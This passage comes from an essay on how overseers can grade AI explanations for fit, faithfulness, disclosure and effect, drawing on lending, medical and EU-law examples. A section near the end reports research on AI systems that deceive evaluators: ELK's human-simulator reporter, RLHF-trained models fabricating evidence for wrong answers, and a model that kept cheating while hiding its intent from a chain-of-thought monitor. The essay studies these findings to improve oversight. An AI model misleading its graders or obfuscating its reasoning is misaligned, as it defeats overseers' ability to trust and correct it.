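| Rating of the model's fairness across races, from 1 to 7 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent in the other groups. Their wrong predictions were also more often due to following the model. In the group with the least information, 12 of the 28 participants noticed a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other groups. Nobody worked out exactly how the model made its predictions.

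The accuracy statistics, for example, are true but imply something false. The model was right 93.7 percent of the time, which sounds impressive, but so many candidates passed that predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8 percent of the time.

Each group had fewer than 30 people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain, and the groups' ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. No group learned the model's actual rule, so the study can't show how much a relevant explanation would have helped. But its results agree with those for agent A, and with the earlier studies Correll and colleagues mention of "placebic" and "empty" explanations, which can persuade people just by looking informative. An organization can also select explanations that make a biased model look fair, so neither a reader's satisfaction nor the amount of detail is evidence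 that an explanation is honest.

### Say that the account is simplified

The easiest remedy is a disclaimer. Xuan and colleagues describe a model that predicts diabetes and an explanation that lists glucose as the most important factor for one patient. A note could warn the doctor that glucose may not be the most important factor in general.

They doubt that disclaimers are enough. Any explanation leaves out far too much to list, and readers have to understand a warning before they can use it. A disclaimer also tells readers what not to conclude, but not what is true.

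Grice's account suggests why some disclaimers work better than others. A speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a clause, but the clause has to address that implicature. If the lender adds only "This explanation is simplified," the applicant with four problems can't tell which of her conclusions to give up. She can if the lender writes "Correcting other problems might help you more than correcting these two." A specific warning takes only one sentence, but the lender must first find out what applicants are likely to infer.

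### Add a second explanation

Xuan and colleagues propose complementary explanations, in which a second explanation corrects the misunderstanding the first is likely to cause. In their example, a model predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack, and a feature attribution ranks cholesterol as the biggest factor, ahead of blood pressure and exercise. The patient may conclude that lowering her cholesterol would be enough. A counterfactual explanation then shows that slightly lower blood pressure together with more exercise would change the prediction. The counterfactual alone might have made her think cholesterol hardly mattered, but the attribution prevents that.

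A good pair has to overlap to some extent, or the reader can't connect the two parts. Xuan and colleagues express the amount of new information that a second explanation Y adds to a first explanation X as

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in Y, and I(X; Y) is the amount that X and Y share. Adding a counterfactual to a set of decision rules provides little new information, because both describe the feature values that lead to an outcome. Adding a counterfactual to a ranking of features over all patients provides a lot, but the two share so little that readers may not be able to make sense of them together.

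The formula measures how much a second explanation adds, not whether it prevents the mistake the reader would otherwise make. Correll and colleagues' participants received plenty of new, true information, which made them trust a discriminatory model more. An organization should therefore first identify the false inference, then choose a second explanation containing the fact that would prevent it.

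Misunderstandings are easy to miss. In the heart attack example, both explanations describe only the model, but the patient will probably take them as medical advice. Xuan and colleagues have not yet tested with users whether their pairs prevent more misunderstandings than disclaimers do.

### Let the reader ask

Readers could also explore the model themselves, by changing inputs or asking questions. This suits auditors, who know what they are looking for and have time to look. It also lets an applicant ask about her own case, such as whether paying off a credit card would have helped.

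However, as Xuan and colleagues point out, nobody can guarantee that users will find what they need to know, and the order in which they see explanations can affect what they conclude. A reader with a false belief is least likely to ask, because she thinks she already has the answer. The woman who doesn't know that her sex affected her loan application has no reason to try changing that field. Letting users ask questions is therefore a useful addition to an explanation that passes the three-question test, but it doesn't make up for failing the test. Similarly, Masters and colleagues list making the full data behind a decision available on request as one of several guidelines.

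For many organizations, the best combination is probably a short explanation, one sentence that prevents the most likely serious misunderstanding, and a way to ask for more detail.

### Does every explanation mislead someone?

A critic could object that every explanation would fail this test. If a lender sends 10,000 notices, somebody will misread each sentence. Adding a sentence to help one reader may confuse another. Martens and colleagues conclude that no explanation is good for everyone, because purposes and audiences vary.

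The objection fails because the test concerns the inferences that the intended readers are likely to make, so one mistaken reader is not enough to condemn an explanation. The test can also be applied by degrees. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 applicants misunderstand a notice and so fix the wrong problem, and that an extra sentence reduces the number to 40 while confusing 10 others. The new notice still misleads some people, but the lender has no good reason to keep the old one. How many misunderstandings are tolerable depends on how much harm they do. A misleading explanation of a film recommendation wastes an evening, while one that makes a doctor recheck the wrong reading could be dangerous.

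An explainer can't foresee every misreading, but can be expected to ask some readers what they understood and to correct the text if several make the same mistake. A lender that does this can point to those steps if an applicant still misreads its notice and calls it deceptive.

When readers differ too much for one text to suit them all, they can receive different explanations. Getting less detail than others does not in itself mislead anyone. But Abramowitz and Mattei warn that explanations tailored to each person's standards may contradict one another. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that a single late payment always means refusal, and tells a regulator that its model weighs late payments against income. Both may be satisfied, but at least one has received a false account of the rule. Neither can discover this from the applicant's record and the refusal alone. An auditor who collects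 both explanations can see the contradiction without inspecting the model.

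## Grade explanations for oversight

A regulator, an internal auditor or a hospital's safety committee may have to decide whether an organization can keep using its explanations. An overseer can't check every explanation, so it has to grade a sample and decide what counts as good enough. The steps so far suggest four separate grades.

| Grade | What the overseer wants to know | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
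| Fit | Does the explanation answer this reader's question? | Compare it with a written version of the question, including the foil and the kind of reason |
| Faithfulness | Are its claims true of the model? | Turn them into predictions and rerun the model |
| Disclosure | Does it mention the simplifications that matter to this reader? | List what it omits or distorts, and put each item through the three-question test |
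| Effect | Do readers decide better with it than without it? | Give readers cases with and without the explanation, including cases where the AI is wrong |

The overseer should write the question down before reading the explanation, because people can easily mistake a fluent answer for an answer to their question. Fit is worth grading first because grading it takes little effort, and no test on the model will reveal that a true statement answers the wrong question. The people who built the system should not grade effect, because they already know what the explanation is supposed to mean.

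The refusal notice that cited late payments and inquiries gets a good grade for faithfulness, since the model used both factors and they had the largest Shapley values. It answers the question "Which factors account for most of the gap between me and an approved applicant?" but not "What should I fix?", because correcting her credit utilization would have helped the applicant more. It gets a poor grade for disclosure because it doesn't mention the other two problems, and a poor grade for effect if applicants who read it work on the wrong problem. The lender can see from these separate grades that it can keep its method but needs to add a sentence to the notice, which it couldn't learn from an overall mark of 6 out of 10.

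### One score or four

Van Fraassen considered a similar problem at the end of his account of how to evaluate answers. He had no formula for weighing how likely an answer is to be true against how strongly it favors the topic, and he doubted "the value of attempting to combine all these aspects" into one measurement. He was writing about scientific explanation and had other aspects in mind, but his doubt applies here too.

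Averaging grades lets a high grade in one area make up for a very low one in another. For example, two explanations might be graded out of 10. The first gives a false reason that usually accompanies the real one, so it predicts the model's behavior well, and it is labeled as simplified. The second is plain and somewhat clumsy.

| | Fit | Faithfulness | Disclosure | Effect | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
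| False but useful | 9 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 7.0 |
| Plain and true | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.75 |

The false explanation has the better average score. Different weights would reverse the order, but then the result depends on the weights, and the organization that wants its explanation approved has a reason to push for weights that favor it.

There is a reasonable case for merging the four grades, though. An overseer eventually has to make a single decision to approve or reject the explanation. A regulator that supervises hundreds of lenders needs some way to compare them. And an overseer that publishes four grades and then decides by instinct is still weighing them, but without disclosing how.

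Requiring a minimum score on each grade addresses most of these concerns. The overseer makes one decision, approving an explanation only if it passes all four, so good readability can't make up for a failure in faithfulness. With a minimum of 5, the false explanation fails. A weighted average does little harm when used to rank the explanations that pass, and explanatory virtues such as simplicity can break ties.

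One drawback of minimums is that they rule out an explanation that narrowly misses one of them but is otherwise excellent. If every available explanation fails somewhere, the overseer may have to accept one anyway. It should then record which failure it accepted and why, because a score doesn't show this.

### An explanation people like and one that works

Suppose a lender tests two ways of explaining its model's refusals, a friendly paragraph and a dry table of factors with a note on how they combine. Readers rate each explanation from 1 to 7, then predict what the model will decide about similar applicants.

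| | Paragraph | Table |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Correct predictions without the explanation | 70% | 70% |
| Correct predictions with it | 71% | 82% |
| Normalized simulatability gain | 0.01 / 0.30 ≈ 0.03 | 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.40 |

Readers make 30 mistakes per 100 predictions without an explanation, 29 with the paragraph, and 18 with the table. The paragraph's small improvement may be due to chance, which would often produce a difference of a point or two with 1,000 predictions in each condition.

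The table is clearly better for oversight, provided it also passes the other three grades. A lender that chose by rating would choose the paragraph instead. The rating is still somewhat informative, because people may not finish a table they dislike. The lender should therefore try to make the table more pleasant and then repeat the prediction test.

Researchers often grade explanations by what readers think of them. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, interviewed ten people about how they recognize fake product reviews. They used the answers to write instructions for a language model, which then explained the verdicts of a fake-review detector. In a study with 166 participants, people rated these explanations higher than highlighted words for understandability, satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions.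 But an explanation built from people's ideas about fake reviews should please them whether or not the detector uses the same clues. Naveed and colleagues themselves warn that free-form explanations can persuade too much.

In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) argue more directly for putting comprehension first. They say that when an AI system recommends a change of dose, a practitioner can't tell from a list such as "age +0.12, blood pressure −0.08, kidney function +0.15" why the change makes clinical sense. They want systems that answer "Why does this make sense?" to complement methods that answer "How did the algorithm decide?"

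The practitioner does need an answer to the question about clinical sense, but that answer is a justification, and whether it is right depends on medicine rather than the model. An overseer can grade it as a justification, as long as the vendor doesn't submit it as an account of how the model decided. Meske and colleagues themselves ask how to keep such explanations faithful, and who is responsible when an understandable but imperfect one informs a serious decision. Their evidence comes from interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts, which can show what people want but not whether such explanations would improve their decisions.

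### How many misleading explanations are too many

An average gain can hide the readers whom an explanation misleads. Suppose 5 percent of readers of either version would have predicted correctly without the explanation but predict wrongly after reading it. Over 10,000 decisions, that is 500 people. The paragraph's net improvement of 1 point then means that it corrects 600 mistakes and causes 500. The table also causes 500 mistakes but corrects 1,700.

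Whether 500 is acceptable depends on what happens to those people. The overseer can estimate the share of misled readers who come to harm, decide how many harmed people per 10,000 decisions it would tolerate, and work back to a pass mark:

highest acceptable misleading rate = tolerated number harmed / (10,000 × share of misled readers harmed)

All the figures in this table are invented.

| Use | Harm | Share of misled readers harmed | People harmed at a 5% misleading rate | Number tolerated | Pass mark |
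|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film recommendation | A wasted evening | All | 500 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Loan refusal | Months spent fixing the wrong problem | 1 in 2 | 250 | 50 | 1% |
| Urgent scan | A missed blood clot | 1 in 20 | 25 | 1 | 0.2% |

A 5 percent rate of misleading explanations is well within the limit for films, above the limit for loans, and 25 times the limit for scans. Martens and colleagues similarly expect explanations to face much higher demands in credit scoring or recruitment than in targeted advertising. No experiment can determine what rate to tolerate, so the overseer has to choose a limit and be ready to defend it.

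A stricter pass mark also takes a larger sample to check. If a tester finds no misleading explanation in a random sample of n, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. So the tester needs a sample of about 30 explanations for films, 300 for loans and 1,500 for scans, with none of them misleading. A hospital that has tested its explanations on 50 doctors can't claim to meet a mark of 0.2 percent, even if the test found no misleading explanations.

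Mayne and colleagues found that even Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the models listed, gave highly misleading explanations 5.8 percent of the time. That figure isn't directly comparable with these pass marks, which concern human readers who would otherwise have predicted correctly. But it suggests that nobody should assume, without measuring, that the rate for a model's self-explanations is below 1 percent.

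### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Overseers often want explanations because they hope the doctor or loan officer using the AI will notice when it is wrong. Predicting what a model will do is a different skill from noticing its mistakes, so the effect grade should include a direct test of whether the explanation helps people notice them.

That test should count the AI's wrong and right recommendations separately. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, the AI is wrong in 20, and a doctor who overrules it always makes the opposite decision.

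| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations she overrules, out of 20 | 8 | 6 |
| Right recommendations she overrules, out of 80 | 4 | 0 |
| Correct final decisions, out of 100 | 84 | 86 |

Her accuracy goes up because the explanation makes her agree with the AI more often and the AI is usually right, but she catches fewer of its errors. A vendor could truthfully advertise the improved accuracy to a hospital that wanted a check on the AI, even though the explanation weakened that check.

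In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) reported experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. More recent results are no more encouraging, such as those of Buçinca and colleagues on exercise advice and of Correll and colleagues on a discriminatory model. Martens and colleagues describe how a doctor could accept flawed advice because the explanation doesn't conflict with what she already believes.

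There are exceptions. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI's help. People were less likely to follow the AI's wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. The researchers suggest that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it.

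Perhaps the most useful question an overseer can ask about an explanation is what its reader could do, in the time available, to discover that the recommendation is wrong. For example, "Flagged for low oxygen" helps a doctor catch an error if she can look at the sensor and see that it has slipped off the patient's finger. "Flagged because the patient's overall pattern resembles earlier cases" gives her nothing to check, even if it accurately describes how the system reached its decision.

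### When the explainer learns to please the grader

Grades also affect later explanations. If developers train a model to give explanations that get good grades, it will learn whatever raises the grade, which may not be faithfulness.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, analyzes a version of this problem. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the security camera will show. People watch the predicted video and approve plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. But a plan could let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering internally, even though nothing in the video reveals it.

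Developers could add a second part, the reporter, which reads that internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- The **direct translator** converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor represents a stolen diamond, it answers "no".
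- The **human simulator** works out what a person who saw the plan and the video would believe, and gives that answer. If the tampering is good enough to fool people, it answers "yes".

In the simple cases, people believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same reward, and the training data can't separate them. Mistakes in the data favor the human simulator. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training cases, a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator matches only 990.

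The report claims only that this kind of training doesn't rule out the human simulator, not that it will produce one. Its method is to look for any plausible case in which a proposal fails. One later proposal was to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, since a human simulator would otherwise have little use for that state. But the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* points out that a reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the scenarios a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary with the state without describing it.

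The same ambiguity arises with explanations, although they are about the model's reasons and the diamond example is about facts in the world. Suppose the hospital trains a language model to explain its flags and rewards it when doctors approve. When the scoring model flags a patient for an ordinary medical reason, such as low oxygen, a translator and a simulator would both give that reason. For the patient flagged mainly because of her ward code, the translator would write "ward code" and the simulator would write whatever a doctor reading her notes would expect. Doctors would probably prefer the simulator's answer.

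An experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), showed that training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing. They trained small models on two tasks using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method that rewards a model for output people are likely to approve. One task was to answer questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argue for the answer. The other was to write programs.

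For the reading task, the researchers rewarded the models using scores from another model that imitates human judgments. They tried two such scoring models, one based on judgments of similar arguments and one based on people's general preferences between chatbots. They had too few human judgments to do the same for programming. A pilot study showed that evaluators mostly ran a couple of simple tests on each program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

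Then 35 people had three minutes to evaluate each reading answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to evaluate each program. They earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after |
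|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up by 18.3 points |

The answers themselves hardly became more accurate. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance on reading questions with two possible answers. The trained models had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

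The problem was hard to detect because nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's activations. It recognized flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did no better than guessing on the programs in this study. An overseer should be wary of a detector that has only found deception that researchers trained into a model.

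The models were small and are now old, and three minutes is little time for a long passage. The arguments were also meant to show that an answer was right, rather than to explain why the model gave it. But real evaluators are short of time too, and an explanation of a model's reasons is harder to check than an answer about a text.

In a later experiment, described in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat, while a second model read its chain of thought for signs of cheating. When they lowered the reward too much for those signs, the model often went on cheating but stopped writing that it intended to, so training had improved the text the monitor read more than the model's behavior.

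Developers have lacked good tests for this kind of problem. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Their own measure, simulatability, is partly a response to this lack of tests.

An overseer should therefore ask what an organization rewarded when it trained or selected its explanations. If it rewarded high user ratings, those ratings are no longer evidence of any other quality. Rewarding the prediction gain would be safer, because an explanation can't raise it just by being pleasant. But if the same language model always serves as the observer, the explainer might learn phrases that help only that observer. The overseer should keep some cases and some observers out of the training entirely, and use human readers for at least part of the final test.

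### The case for grading reliability instead

Some philosophers think overseers should not spend their effort on grading explanations. Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it works. They were justified because they had evidence that it did work. Medical theories about why a treatment should help have often been wrong, so a convincing mechanism is a poor substitute for careful trials. London would hold AI systems to the same standard and ask for proof that they are accurate and reliable in a defined use.

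Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma similarly argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) that people can be justified in believing an opaque system's results if a reliable process produces them. Evidence of reliability includes formal checks of the software, tests of whether results hold up when conditions change, the record of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

The experiments on error-catching give this view some support. Even a faithful explanation does not make an unreliable system safe, and if explanations mostly make people agree with the AI, a hospital may protect more patients by testing the AI on the hospital's own records than by showing the AI's reasons on the screen.

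Reliability describes how a system does over many cases, but the person affected has only one. A system that is right 95 percent of the time makes 500 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, and a doctor can't tell from that figure whether her patient is among them. She might find out from an explanation she can check.

A high accuracy rate can also hide an unacceptable rule, as it did with Correll and colleagues' model, which predicted failure for every Black man. Testing each group separately would expose that model, but only if the tester thought of the right groups.

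A lender also can't directly measure how often its refusals were mistakes. Aspirin trials compare patients who took the drug with patients who didn't, but a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. An applicant who learns that the model used a wrong utilization figure can correct a mistaken refusal herself.

Durán and Jongsma accept that even when an algorithm's reliability justifies a doctor in believing its result, the doctor must still decide whether to act on it, and that this decision involves the patient's values as well as the algorithm. So it is sensible to require evidence of reliability before anyone uses the system, and to grade its explanations wherever someone has to check, contest or act on an individual decision.

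### What European law asks for

The European Union already gives people a right to some explanations. The main authority is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, February 27, 2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her insufficiently creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. It also sent her a score that showed very good credit, even though its assessment had led to the refusal.

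An expert appointed by the Austrian court proposed that the company disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which people receive the same value. The company would also provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives a person subject to an automated decision a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. Its main purpose is to let the person express their view and contest the decision. The Court said it could be enough to tell them how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

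Of the four grades, "actually applied" requires faithfulness, and the account CK received seems to fail on that alone. The purpose of contesting the decision is relevant to fit and effect. The Court's suggestion is in effect a counterfactual explanation, which would tell CK more than US notice rules do, since those don't require a lender to state how a factor counted. But a counterfactual can leave out the main reason, so an overseer who takes the purpose seriously should also ask for the main reasons.

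A company that considers the information a trade secret must still give it to an authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports. This suits the grading procedure because the authority can test the model while the customer receives only the explanation.

The GDPR right in this case covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI system's output. It applies to most of the "high-risk" uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include assessing creditworthiness. A person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it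 harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer, the organization using the system, must provide the explanation, rather than the company that built it.

It is not entirely clear when this right takes effect. Article 86 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, when the Act became generally applicable, because it isn't among the exceptions reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But an amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed until December 2, 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. Until then, a deployer can argue that nobody can use the right because no system legally counts as high-risk yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the postponed rules but doesn't discuss this consequence for Article 86.

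Even after that date, the Act will generally cover high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A private lender could therefore keep an old scoring system outside Article 86 for years. But if that system refuses people without any human involvement, the lender already owes them the explanation the Court described in CK's case.
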